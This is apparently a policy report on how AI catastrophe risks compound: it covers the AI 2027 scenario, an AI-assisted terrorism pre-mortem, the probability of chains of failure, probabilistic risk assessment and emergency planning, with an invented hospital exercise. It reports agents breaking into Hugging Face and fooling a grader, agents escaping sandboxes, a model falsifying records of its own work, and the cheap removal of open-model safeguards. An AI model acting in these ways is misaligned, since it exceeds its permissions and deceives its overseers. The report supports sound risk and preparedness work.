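The failures are connected in most of the ways that real ones are. The theft weakens a defence against misalignment, because the committee would find it easier to pause if no rival were close, but it does not cause Agent-4's misalignment. Adoption makes switching the models off more disruptive. Competition contributes to both the hurried training and the quick release.

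| Step in *AI 2027* | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model breaks its developer's rules during training or tests | Happened at several developers |
| Staff see warning signs and let the work continue | Happened at OpenAI in June, but developers later paused work several times |
| A foreign government steals a leading model | Not among the incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 |
| A model deliberately shapes its successor to serve its own goals | Not known to have happened; experiments show only that traits can pass between models |
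| Institutions depend on a model so heavily that they resist switching it off | Partly; the suspension of Fable 5 came too early to test this |
| AI systems gain lasting control and use it to kill people | Assumed |

The first row supports the later rows only weakly. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to pass a test, whereas Agent-4 has a goal that lasts beyond any one task and hides it from people who are looking for it. A developer could have many models like OpenAI's and none like Agent-4. Still, agents that organise by the hundred and try to fool a grader have some of the skills Agent-4 would need, so the incident makes that part of the story easier to believe than it was in 2025.

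The pauses are at least weak evidence against the scenario. Its darker ending requires people to see the danger and carry on because of the race. In 2026, leading developers paused when they saw smaller dangers, although none had to give up a decisive lead to do so.

### The Belfer Center's terrorist attack

In October 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published a study of a smaller catastrophe, a major terrorist attack carried out with help from AI. An attack counts as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The study is a "pre-mortem", which means imagining that a failure has already happened and asking what led to it. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote the study, described it in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*

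Casper expects the AI in such an attack to be either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. The chain begins in training, when a developer decides what the model will learn. A model that can help with legitimate virology experiments can probably help with dangerous ones too, so he recommends filtering much of the hazardous research out of the training data. After training, the developer of a closed model can train it to refuse, monitor its inputs and outputs, and watch for customers who keep asking about the same dangerous subject. With an open-weight model, most of these later safeguards disappear.

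According to Casper, removing an open model's refusals costs at most a few thousand dollars, and often somebody else has already done it. He says a search of Hugging Face finds about 15,000 models altered this way. That number suggests safeguards are easy to remove, but most of these models may be too weak to help with an attack.

Terrorists have tried to use AI. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who said the group had used leading AI systems since 2023. They described asking for help with captured weapons, bombs, drones and failed attacks. Some of the uses look harmless on their own, such as learning to jump a motorcycle over a defensive trench. The article argues that small gains like these can add up to new abilities. This is the accumulative argument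 applied to one organisation.

The same article reports that America's Government Accountability Office got four leading chatbots to produce viable plans for terrorist attacks. It also says that no known case has reached the level of a mass-casualty attack.

Other specialists are more doubtful. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* finds limited evidence that AI significantly improves what terrorists can do, and notes that they have usually preferred cheap and reliable tools. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". These views are compatible with the interviews if AI's help is real but modest. The interviews cannot show how much AI helps, because former fighters are recalling their own experience and nobody can compare their attacks with those they would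 have carried out without AI.

One way to organise the question is to split the expected harm into three parts, as *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) does:

expected harm = attempts × P(success) × severity

If AI raised each part by half, the expected harm would be 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 times as large. But AI would not necessarily raise each part by the same amount. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* argues that severity is still limited because AI can help plan an attack, but major barriers to carrying it out remain. It also finds that the know-how passed on through conflict zones has so far been human skill, not knowledge of AI.

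| Step in the terrorism scenario | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Capable models exist whose safeguards people can remove or get around | Happened |
| Terrorists use AI to prepare attacks | Happened, according to former members of one group |
| AI's help makes an attack succeed or kill more people | Claimed by former fighters, but not measured |
| The attack passes the study's threshold because of that help | No established case |
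| Governments respond with harsh restrictions on AI | Assumed |

The fourth row is hard to judge because it can be unclear whether AI increased the number of deaths. Suppose an armed group kills 60 people, enough to pass the threshold for deaths, after asking a chatbot how to cross a trench. The group might have killed as many without the chatbot. By one estimate, CrowdStrike's faulty update cost more than five times the threshold for damage, so a cyberattack could pass that threshold without injuring anybody.

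The last row would extend the chain into the diffusion stage. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) suggests that a major attack could lead to unpredictable rules on safety filters, surveillance, exports and model distribution. Badly designed rules could also take useful models away from network defenders, as the June order did with Mythos 5.

Casper says that "something's eventually going to happen", and that there are credible risks within months or a year or two, if not already. The first claim is weaker than it sounds because nearly anything possible will happen eventually if the danger persists. For example, an event with a 5% chance each year has a 64% chance of happening within 20 years and a 92% chance within 50. His more useful prediction is that an open-weight model might match the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas. This prediction depends on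 open models staying about six months behind, which fits AISI's tentative estimate.

### The arithmetic of chains

The usual objection to scenarios like these is that long chains are improbable. If a catastrophe needs six steps, and each is as likely as a coin landing heads, the chance of all six is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.016

or 1.6%. Adding a seventh step would halve it again. A scenario writer who finds each step quite plausible may not notice how quickly the product shrinks.

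The calculation is right only if the steps are independent. In general, the chance of a whole chain is the chance of the first step, times the chance of the second given that the first has happened, times the chance of the third given the first two, and so on:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1, …, 5)

Suppose the first step again has a 50% chance, but each later step has an 80% chance once its predecessor has occurred. The chance of the whole chain is then

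0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.16

or 16%, ten times as much.

Links between steps can make the whole chain more likely without making any single step more likely. Suppose the first step has a 50% chance, and each later step has an 80% chance if the previous one happens and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Each later step then also has a 50% chance, since half of 80% plus half of 20% is 50%. Two forecasters could agree on the chance of every step and still differ tenfold on the chance of the whole chain, because one of them treats the steps as unrelated.

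The result is sensitive to the strength of the links:

| Chance of each later step, given the one before | Chance of all six steps |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 70% | 8.4% |
| 80% | 16% |
| 90% | 30% |

In the first row, each step makes the probability of the next less than 50%. This can happen when an early failure acts as a warning. The theft of a leading model might lead developers to secure the next one properly, and a frightening test result might lead to a pause. Scenario writers tend to leave out such corrections because a sensible response to the second step would end the story.

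So the objection is sound against anyone who lists six plausible steps and calls the result likely, but it doesn't show that the probability of the result is negligible. To show that, a critic would have to argue, for each link, that it is weak or that people would break it in time.

In *AI 2027*, the most important step may be from a model that cheats on tests to one with lasting goals of its own. Readers will give this step a probability near 80% if they think such goals follow naturally from more training of the same kind, but far lower if they think cheating is a narrow habit. Those who put it far lower can accept everything else in the scenario without finding the ending likely. In the terrorism scenario, the weakest step is probably from getting a plan from a chatbot to carrying it out.

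### Several routes to one outcome

A low chance for one chain does not mean a low chance for the outcome, because there may be other ways to get there. A terrorist could use an open-weight model, trick a closed one or steal a login to an account with weaker filters. If any of *n* independent routes will do, and each has chance *p*, then

P(outcome) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Five routes with a 1.6% chance each give 7.6%, and twenty give 27%. Three routes with a 16% chance each give about 42%.

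But routes are seldom independent either. Suppose that the three routes all begin with the same step, such as the development of a model with a certain dangerous ability, and that this step has a 50% chance. After it, each route needs five more steps at 80%, which gives each a 33% chance of being completed. The chance that at least one succeeds is

0.5 × [1 − (1 − 0.33)³] ≈ 0.35

or 35% instead of 42%. However many routes people add, the total cannot go above 50%, because none of them works without the shared first step.

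Whether the routes are separate or share a first step matters more for prevention than for the total risk. If three separate routes each have a 16% chance, blocking one lowers the risk only from 42% to 30%. If they share a first step, preventing that step blocks all three. This is a reason to look for common steps before arguing about the details of any one scenario. It also supports some of the measures Casper recommends for the training stage, since a model that never learned a dangerous skill is less useful to an attacker by every route. However, someone may be able to teach it the skill later.

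Someone who has written ten catastrophe scenarios may count them as ten routes to catastrophe, even though several differ only in names and dates. Two scenarios should count separately only if a defence that stopped one could leave the other possible.

### Why detail persuades

A detailed story usually feels more believable than a vague one, but each added detail is something else that has to be true. For any two events,

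P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group gave the higher figure, although a break in relations after an invasion cannot be more likely than a break for any reason.

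The invasion gave forecasters a reason for the diplomatic break. Forecasters given no reason may not think of one, and so judge the break improbable. *AI 2027* gives reasons throughout, with months, model names and a committee. These reasons and details make the scenario easy to follow, but they should not make anyone think it more likely.

The opposite error is to reject a scenario because its details are improbable. The chance that a company will face a vote over a misaligned model in one particular month, after one particular theft, is close to zero, but so is the chance of any other equally detailed story. It is more useful to ask how likely it is that a developer will find serious misalignment and have a strong reason to continue. This could happen without a theft, with a different country involved, or with a rival nearby.

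One advantage of detail is that people can check it. Unlike the claim that AI might get out of control, the claim that agents will communicate through a channel their developer overlooked is specific enough to test, and in 2026 it turned out to be true.

A vivid scenario can also draw attention away from others. A second article from the Combating Terrorism Center describes senior officials in the Bush administration who were so preoccupied with threats from states such as Iraq that they discounted al-Qaeda. A government that prepared only for the events in *AI 2027* could similarly overlook other threats from AI.

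### Probabilistic risk assessment

Engineers have a more systematic way to deal with chains. In probabilistic risk assessment, which the aerospace industry took up during the Apollo programme and nuclear regulators later adopted, they start with an event such as a loss of power and work through what might happen next. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in ten years, its emergency generators fail to start once in 100 times, and the last cooling system fails in one of ten such cases. The chance of damage to the reactor by this route is then

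0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001

a year, or once in 10,000 years. The assessors repeat this for other routes, add them up and see which part would be most worth improving.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why this method does not carry over directly to AI. Engineers can divide a power system into generators, breakers and transformers, measure how often each fails and combine the results. Nobody can yet divide a neural network this way. Fine-tuning or a new release can also change how a model behaves, and the model may fail in a way that nobody included in the diagram. For example, OpenAI's engineers would have had to list agents leaving notes for one another in the software store as a possible fault before an agent did it.

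The adapted method therefore starts from features of the AI system instead of from parts that might break. Assessors look at what the system can do, what dangerous subjects it knows about and what it has access to. From each feature they trace possible paths forward to harm, and they also work backwards from harms to the features that could cause them. The paths run through four areas:

- the system's internal workings, such as habits it learned in training
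- its interactions with other systems, including other AI agents
- its interactions with its immediate surroundings
- the spread of effects through society

The Hugging Face attack fits this order fairly well. It began with habits learned in training, then moved through the message board to the package store and the leaked logins. It barely reached the fourth area, and an assessor would want to know what might have made it go further.

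According to Wisakanto and colleagues, the two ends of the path are the hardest to assess, because a model's internal workings are difficult to interpret and effects on society are too complex to test. The middle is easier, since an engineer can check whether a sandbox has a route to the internet. This suggests that assessors will usually have better evidence about the links that security teams can repair than about what led the model to try to escape or how far the harm would spread.

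For each path, assessors need an explanation of how one step leads to the next, and evidence from tests, inspections of the model or experience with similar systems. They also record their assumptions. Tests show only the minimum a model can do. A model that fails to break into a simulated network might succeed with better tools or more time, so a failed test doesn't justify giving that step a probability of zero.

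Assessors using this method give broad probability bands, typically a factor of ten wide, instead of exact probabilities. They might estimate that a step has a 1% to 10% chance of occurring if the previous step occurs. These bands reflect the assessors' uncertainty, but they widen quickly along a chain. Three such steps in a row have a combined chance of between one in a million and one in 1,000. That range may be enough to show that one path deserves attention before another, but it is too wide to support a precise estimate such as 0.02%.

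Severity may be easier to estimate than probability. The American government has for years required insurers to estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, published in AI Frontiers, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter proposes the same exercise for the worst AI risks. An insurer can estimate the damage from a week without electricity in a large city without knowing how likely AI is to cause one. The exercise would also make people describe the event precisely enough for others to disagree with them.

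### Figures for how risks interact

Summarising all this in a grid that shows how much each risk increases each of the others can make estimates look like measurements. Six risks have 30 such links, since each can affect five others. The grid might list model theft as making misalignment 1.4 times as likely, and misalignment as making an economic crisis 1.2 times as likely. A computer could then calculate a precise total from these estimates.

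To measure even one link, a researcher would have to know how often the second failure follows the first and how often it happens without the first. If the second failure had followed in three of four cases, the estimate would be 75%, but with so few cases a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%.

If all five links in the six-step chain had that range, and the first step still had a 50% chance, the chance of the whole chain could be anywhere from 0.01% to 48%. The true uncertainty is somewhat smaller, because all five links are unlikely to be at the same end of the range, but it is still far too large for the second digit of any estimate to be meaningful.

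Expert opinion can fill the gaps, but it is not data, and asking more experts does not help much if they have all read the same scenarios. A figure based on opinion is useful when its author discloses that basis, gives a range and shows whether the conclusion holds at both ends of the range. A grid of interactions whose figures lack these deserves little more weight than a paragraph claiming that the risks make each other worse.

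Incident lists cannot supply the missing numbers by themselves, because people investigate and publish the cases where one failure led to another. Cases where an agent got out of its sandbox and did nothing, or a leaked login went unused, mostly go unrecorded. AISI's report on its own tests is more useful because it gives the number of runs as well as the number of incidents. Its rate of unauthorised action for Mythos 5, measured with an open internet connection, is an estimate of one link under one set of conditions. Repeating the same tasks with the connection closed, and counting how often the model tried to get out, would show how much of the danger came from the model and how much from the open connection.

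---

This note is for the editor and is not part of the report. The section gives only the basic distinction between decisive and accumulative risk, and leaves out Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" scenario, her objections and her replies. According to the researcher's note, a tool refused access to the PhilArchive record of what appears to be the same paper, with an instruction not to look for it under another address. The note says the researcher went on reading this copy after that notice, and that it needs checking before use. I found no sign that anyone had cleared it, so I did not draw on it. I can add that part if you confirm that the copy may be used.

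I was given no pages on *AI 2027*, the Tversky and Kahneman experiment or Perrow's phrase "normal accidents" beyond a brief mention, so those details come from general knowledge and should be checked.

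## How emergency plans cope with several failures at once

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan off from the electricity grid. Emergency generators started, but about 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded the plant. Three of its six reactors had been running, and all three melted down. The plant's emergency plans assumed that only one reactor would be in trouble. In its 2015 report on the accident, the International Atomic Energy Agency criticised the planners for not considering a crisis at several reactors on one site. Governments and AI developers now have emergency plans too, and some of these could have the same gap.

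### Shared power and shared staff at Fukushima

TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, expected a reactor that lost power to draw it from a neighbouring reactor. That is sensible if reactors lose power separately, but the tsunami left five of the six without it. Units 1 to 4 had no neighbour that could supply them. One generator at unit 6 kept running, and workers used it to supply unit 5 as well. Units 5 and 6, which had been shut down for inspection before the earthquake, escaped a meltdown.

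The reactors also shared people and equipment. One site manager directed the work on all of them from a single emergency centre. Once normal cooling failed, crews needed fire engines to pump water into the reactors, but only one of the plant's three was usable at first.

Then explosions at two reactors set back work at a third. On March 12, crews had just laid a cable to bring power from a generator truck to unit 2 when hydrogen exploded at unit 1 and damaged the cable. Two days later, an explosion at unit 3 wrecked fire engines and hoses that workers had set up for unit 2, whose cooling failed the same day. Unit 2's cooling had kept working for almost three days, so restoring power in that time could have helped, though the reactor might still have melted down.

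### What AI emergency plans provide for

China's National Emergency Response Plan, issued in February 2025, states that emergencies are often connected, may happen at the same time and may set off others, and it calls for a coordinated response. If an emergency is too much for one level of government, the next level up provides support or takes charge. All responders at the scene must work under a single command. The plan also directs officials to raise the response level quickly for unlikely but extreme events.

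The Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery and rebuilding. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, suggest what each phase could involve for AI:

- In the prevention phase, developers decide which safeguards each dangerous capability will require, and open channels to the authorities.
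- In the warning phase, developers test their models and watch for suspicious requests, while companies that rent out computing power look for models copying themselves.
- In the response phase, developers restrict access to the model, and computing companies can cut off its hardware.
- In the recovery phase, investigators look for causes without assigning blame, and staff practise on past incidents and near misses.

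China's national emergency plan mentions AI only once, in a list of things to monitor. It makes the cyberspace regulator responsible for cyber incidents, the health commission for medical emergencies and the police ministry for public security. A faulty model in hospitals during a cyberattack could involve all three. The leadership could set up a joint command, but that takes time, and a command "at the scene" doesn't suit a fault in a model that hospitals all over the country use. A revised AI safety framework, which ETV Bharat reported on in September 2026, updated China's classification of AI risks, but better categories would not settle who takes charge of an event that fits two of them.

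TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, has issued separate guidelines for Chinese companies that offer generative AI. The final version lists ten categories of incident, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). The draft set out four grades of severity and had the company's response team assess each incident and activate the relevant plan, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security*. Grading incidents one at a time can understate the danger, because two moderate incidents that need the same five engineers may be severe together.

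Some Chinese measures don't depend on knowing what caused a failure. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that guidelines from May 2026 require developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Earlier that year, regulators restricted OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, at state-owned companies and government agencies. This reduced the risk of unauthorised actions from all three causes named in an official warning that Zhang and colleagues quote: misleading instructions, faulty settings and malicious takeover.

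*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) considers how the United States could prepare for three threats: a model that escapes human control, a foreign power that steals a model, and users who get round a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. In the first scenario, a company under competitive pressure lets a new model automate much of its research, and some employees are worried but don't know whom in government to tell. The proposals include a hotline staffed by AI specialists, government inspectors inside the companies, a federal AI emergency unit, plans with agreed triggers, and regular drills. The paper also recommends that the government settle each department's responsibilities beforehand, because AI risks could cascade across departmental boundaries. That would avoid arguments during an emergency, although a department with a clear role can still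 run short of staff.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, published *Deployment Corrections* in 2023 as a framework for developers whose models turn out to be dangerous after release. The developer can block particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove a capability, forbid certain uses or shut the model down. Having several options helps when two incidents overlap, because a developer may be able to stop one group of users without cutting off another. But the framework is mainly about one developer correcting one model.

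Zhang and colleagues counted twelve companies that had published frontier safety policies by December 2025. These policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and say which safeguards the company will add when a model reaches one. Anthropic has had thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction and for automating AI research, and OpenAI has had them for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold.

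Separate thresholds for each risk make sense for testing, since a biologist and a hacker look for different things. But the risks still interact. A model that is good at finding software flaws is more dangerous if it also tends to evade monitoring, even if it falls just short of both thresholds. A capability threshold also doesn't adjust to other events, such as an attack that is already occupying half the company's security staff.

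Commitments to stop development have weakened. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues cite this as a reason to require such pauses by law. They also say they are more interested in preventing emergencies than in responding to them, and most company policies seem to have a similar emphasis.

| Plan | Who acts | Trigger | Simultaneous incidents |
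|---|---|---|---|
| China's national plan | Local government first, then higher levels | Severity of the emergency | Calls for a coordinated response, but gives no agency charge of AI |
| Wasil and colleagues' proposals | Federal AI unit and other departments | Red lines agreed for each scenario | Ask for clear roles in case risks cascade |
| *Deployment Corrections* | The developer | Danger found after release | Offers partial restrictions, mainly for one model at a time |
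| Company policies | The developer | A threshold for each dangerous capability | Usually treat each risk separately |

Many countries have yet to make reliable arrangements for even one AI incident. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information. Two-thirds had fairly stable arrangements for spotting signs of risk, but only about 40% had them for responding and recovering. Seven countries had such arrangements for sharing warnings and holding exercises across borders, and six had them for reporting incidents and near misses. An arrangement that looks stable in public documents may still fail in an emergency.

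### An exercise with two failures

In this invented exercise, 300 hospitals use one developer's model to check prescriptions and to help their security teams sort alerts. The developer has 12 people who can handle serious incidents.

**08:00.** A monitoring tool flags a test in which the model altered the record of its own work. Two engineers start to investigate.

At 09:00, they repeat the test 50 times, and the model alters the record in three of the runs. The hospitals use the same version. None has complained, but a hospital would have trouble noticing a false record.

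At 10:00, criminals encrypt the patient records of two hospitals and demand money. A security company finds that the criminals are using an open-weight model to adapt the attack to each hospital.

**11:00.** Six more hospitals report intruders. At one, the developer's model keeps a record of the night's alerts, and that record has a gap. The model may have caused the gap, the criminals may have deleted the entries, or they may have taken over the model's account. Nine of the developer's 12 responders are now helping hospitals, which leaves three to investigate the model.

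**12:00.** The developer has to decide whether to suspend the model. Suppose that leaving it on lets attackers reach 10 more hospitals by the next morning if the model is sound, and 40 if it is hiding intruders. Suspending it lets them reach 25 either way, because the security teams will be slower. The developer could also switch the model to a limited mode, in which it can only advise and a person checks every alert it dismisses. Attackers would then reach 14 more hospitals if the model is sound and 20 if it is hiding intruders.

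Let *q* be the chance that the model is faulty in this way. The expected number of further victims is

keep running: 10 + 30*q*

limited mode: 14 + 6*q*

suspend: 25

| Chance that the model is faulty | Keep running | Limited mode | Suspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.5 | 14.3 | 25 |
| 20% | 16 | 15.2 | 25 |
| 80% | 34 | 18.8 | 25 |

Limited mode is the best choice whenever *q* is above about 17%. Two managers who put the chance at 20% and 80% should therefore both choose limited mode, and they can act before they agree on the cause. Suspension might be better with other figures, and the calculation leaves out harm from wrong prescriptions. Limited mode is available only if the developer built it in advance and the hospitals have enough staff to check the alerts.

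**14:00.** The hospitals need to know that the prescription checks may be unreliable. But a public warning would tell the criminals that security teams at 300 hospitals have a weakened tool. The developer could warn the hospitals privately first. If each has a 1% chance of leaking the warning within a day, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

or 95%. A private warning therefore buys a few hours at most, which may be enough for hospitals to bring in extra pharmacists. The warning should describe what the model did and what to do about it, and leave the cause open.

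The law also limits how long the developer can wait before reporting an incident. As Zhang and colleagues explain, California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York will require reports of safety incidents within 72 hours from January 2027. The European Union's code of practice allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report serious cybersecurity breaches. The same few people may have to write several reports while still dealing with the attack.

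**16:00.** Two hospitals ask for a version of the model without its usual cyber filters. The filters are blocking their analysis of the attack, as other filters blocked Hugging Face's analysis in July. If the attack were the only problem, the developer might well agree. But removing the filters would give more freedom to a model already under suspicion. Another developer asks for the test records to check its own models. The laboratory records are safe to share, but the hospital records contain patient data.

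By 20:00, all 12 responders have been working since the morning, and nobody is rested enough to take over. The manager should have sent four of them home at noon, even though that would have seemed absurd at the time.

At 08:00 the next day, the investigators find that the criminals got in with stolen passwords and that the model did not help them. At one hospital, though, the model had left failed checks out of its record, which hid the intruders for five hours. The two failures had separate causes, but the incomplete record weakened the hospital's defence against the intrusion. The investigators could estimate the added harm by comparing that hospital with others whose records were complete.

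Several of the developer's decisions pulled in opposite directions, and no single person had authority over all of them.

| Decision | Reason to do it | Reason not to | Who has authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the model | Stops false records and bad advice | Hospitals lose a tool during an attack | The developer for the service, each hospital for its own use |
| Disclose the fault | Hospitals can check past prescriptions | Criminals learn of a weakness | The developer, within legal deadlines |
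| Remove the filters for defenders | Speeds up analysis | Gives a suspect model more freedom | The developer |
| Share records | Other developers can look for the fault | May expose patients or help attackers | The developer for tests, hospitals for patient data |
| Withdraw the open-weight model | Slows new downloads | Existing copies keep working, and defenders may need it too | Its publisher and the sites that host it |

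In June the US government showed that it could have a model suspended within hours, so at 12:30 the developer might also receive an order that rules out limited mode. An official who knew only about the false records would have good reason to give that order, but one who knew only about the criminals might ask the developer to keep the model running, so at least one person has to hear about both.

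### The exercises governments and companies have held

In June 2024 CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, held a four-hour exercise in which companies and other agencies worked through a cyber incident involving an AI system. After a second exercise that September, CISA published a guide in January 2025 on how companies and the government can share information about such incidents. The guide would help at 16:00 in the invented exercise, when another developer asks for records, but sharing is voluntary and a company afraid of lawsuits may prefer to wait.

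RAND, an American research institute, reported in 2025 on an exercise called Robot Insurgency. Participants played senior national security officials during cyberattacks of unclear origin, and their response depended heavily on whom or what they blamed. This is a good reason to decide in advance on some measures that make sense whoever or whatever is responsible.

Companies disclose little about their own exercises. According to NDTV, OpenAI told Axios that its teams prepare by working through a range of scenarios. The industry's scenarios include a swarm of agents escaping from a test and a criminal finding a new way to misuse a model. Executives are also planning for how politicians and the public would react, and companies hope to influence any laws that follow a disaster. Planning for that reaction protects companies more than hospitals. Some insiders expect a major incident within six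 to 12 months, but neither they nor OpenAI has published results that would show whether anyone is ready.

Other events with similar names have different purposes. The "joint testing exercise" that an international network of government AI institutes reported on in July 2025 tested AI agents, not the people who would respond to an emergency. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026), which came from a discussion in December 2025, argues that monitoring and responding to incidents can supply the evidence governments need to set and enforce red lines. This would help with the choice of triggers.

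In April 2026 the World Health Organization ran Polaris II, an exercise in which several countries practised exchanging information, mobilising staff and coordinating across borders. The World Internet Conference recommends learning from such public health exercises. Besides developers and ministries, an AI version would need to include hospitals and power companies, because they would have to work without the model.

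There seems to be no published AI exercise in which the same responders must handle a misaligned model and an unrelated attack at once. A company may have held one in private, but other companies cannot learn from it.

### Remedies

Joint exercises are probably the cheapest way to start. They can reveal that there is no second shift of staff, or that two agencies each expect the other to call the hospitals. The organisers should record how long each decision took and who lacked authority, then repeat the exercise once the problems are fixed. They should also keep part of the script secret, because participants who know that a second failure is coming will hold staff back for it.

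Reserve staff would ease the shortage of people, and developers could share them. Suppose each of five developers has an emergency in 5% of weeks, and one reserve team can handle one emergency at a time. If the emergencies are independent, two or more developers would need the team in the same week in only about 2% of weeks. With a second shared team, there would be too few teams in only about one week in 900, so keeping a separate team for each developer would be wasteful.

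But if all five developers have the same flaw in the same week, one reserve team can help only one of them, just as TEPCO's plan to borrow power from a neighbouring reactor failed when that reactor had none. After Fukushima, American regulators required each nuclear plant to prepare for a loss of power at all of its reactors at once. The industry responded with portable pumps and generators, generally one more set than each plant had reactors, and two national depots with further equipment. AI developers could likewise combine their own reserves with an outside pool. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a company in trouble could call on experts it had already vetted. Vetting takes weeks, so it can't be left until the emergency.

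With **agreed priorities**, a tired manager would know whom to help first. A simple rule might put immediate danger to life ahead of stolen data, and stolen data ahead of lost business. A hospital would then get help before a bank that pays the developer ten times as much, so the developer should put the rule in its contracts. The parties can also agree on a default, such as switching to limited mode whenever staff confirm a serious fault during an attack. If the priorities are published, though, attackers may choose victims at the bottom of the list.

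**Independent tools** let responders keep working when their main model is under suspicion. But a backup may share a hidden weakness with the main system, as ChatGPT and Claude did in the Cloudflare outage. At Fukushima, two more generators survived the tsunami because they were air-cooled and stood in a different building, but water had ruined the switchgear that connected them to the reactors. A hospital that keeps a backup model should therefore switch off the main one for a day and see what else stops. It should also keep some tools without AI, including a printed list of phone numbers.

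**General resilience** is the broadest remedy. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm from an AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. Societies can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or repair the damage. For the hospitals in the exercise, this might mean taking old software offline, checking unusual requests by telephone and keeping copies of patient records where intruders cannot reach them.

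Adaptation matters most for open-weight models, and it works even when nobody knows what caused the failure. Pharmacists who practise checking prescriptions by hand can keep working after a suspension, a cyberattack or a cut cable. However, many institutions that did not create the risk bear the costs, and small hospitals may be unable to pay. Adaptation is also slow, so hospitals may still need restrictions on the most capable models to give them time to prepare.

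### Whether planning for combinations spreads effort thin

An emergency planner could reasonably object to much of this. Six separate risks can combine in 57 ways if every group of two or more counts:

2⁶ − 6 − 1 = 57

Nobody can write 57 good plans, and trying would take time from the six most likely to be useful. The World Internet Conference's figures strengthen the objection. If most countries lack stable arrangements for responding to one AI incident, they should probably fix that before they rehearse for two at once.

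Simple plans also make sense because single incidents are more frequent than combinations. Suppose single incidents happen ten times a year and cost $10 million each, while a combination happens once in five years and costs $100 million. On average, single incidents cost $100 million a year and combinations cost $20 million. A planner who could cut either cost by a tenth with the same effort should work on single incidents.

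The objection applies most strongly to detailed scripts for particular combinations, and less to measures that help with one failure as well as two, such as spare staff, offline records and a limited mode of operation. In the same example, a measure that cuts both costs by a tenth saves $12 million a year, and the planner does not have to choose which to reduce. The estimate for combinations may also be too low, because planners in a country with few past cases can mistake a rare event for an impossible one.

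TEPCO needed to ask what would happen if the reactor next door had no power either, but it did not need a plan for every pair of damaged reactors. People who plan for AI emergencies can ask a similar question in the exercises they already hold. Halfway through a drill for a single failure, the organiser can take away the main model, half the staff or the person with authority to suspend the service, and see whether the plan still works.
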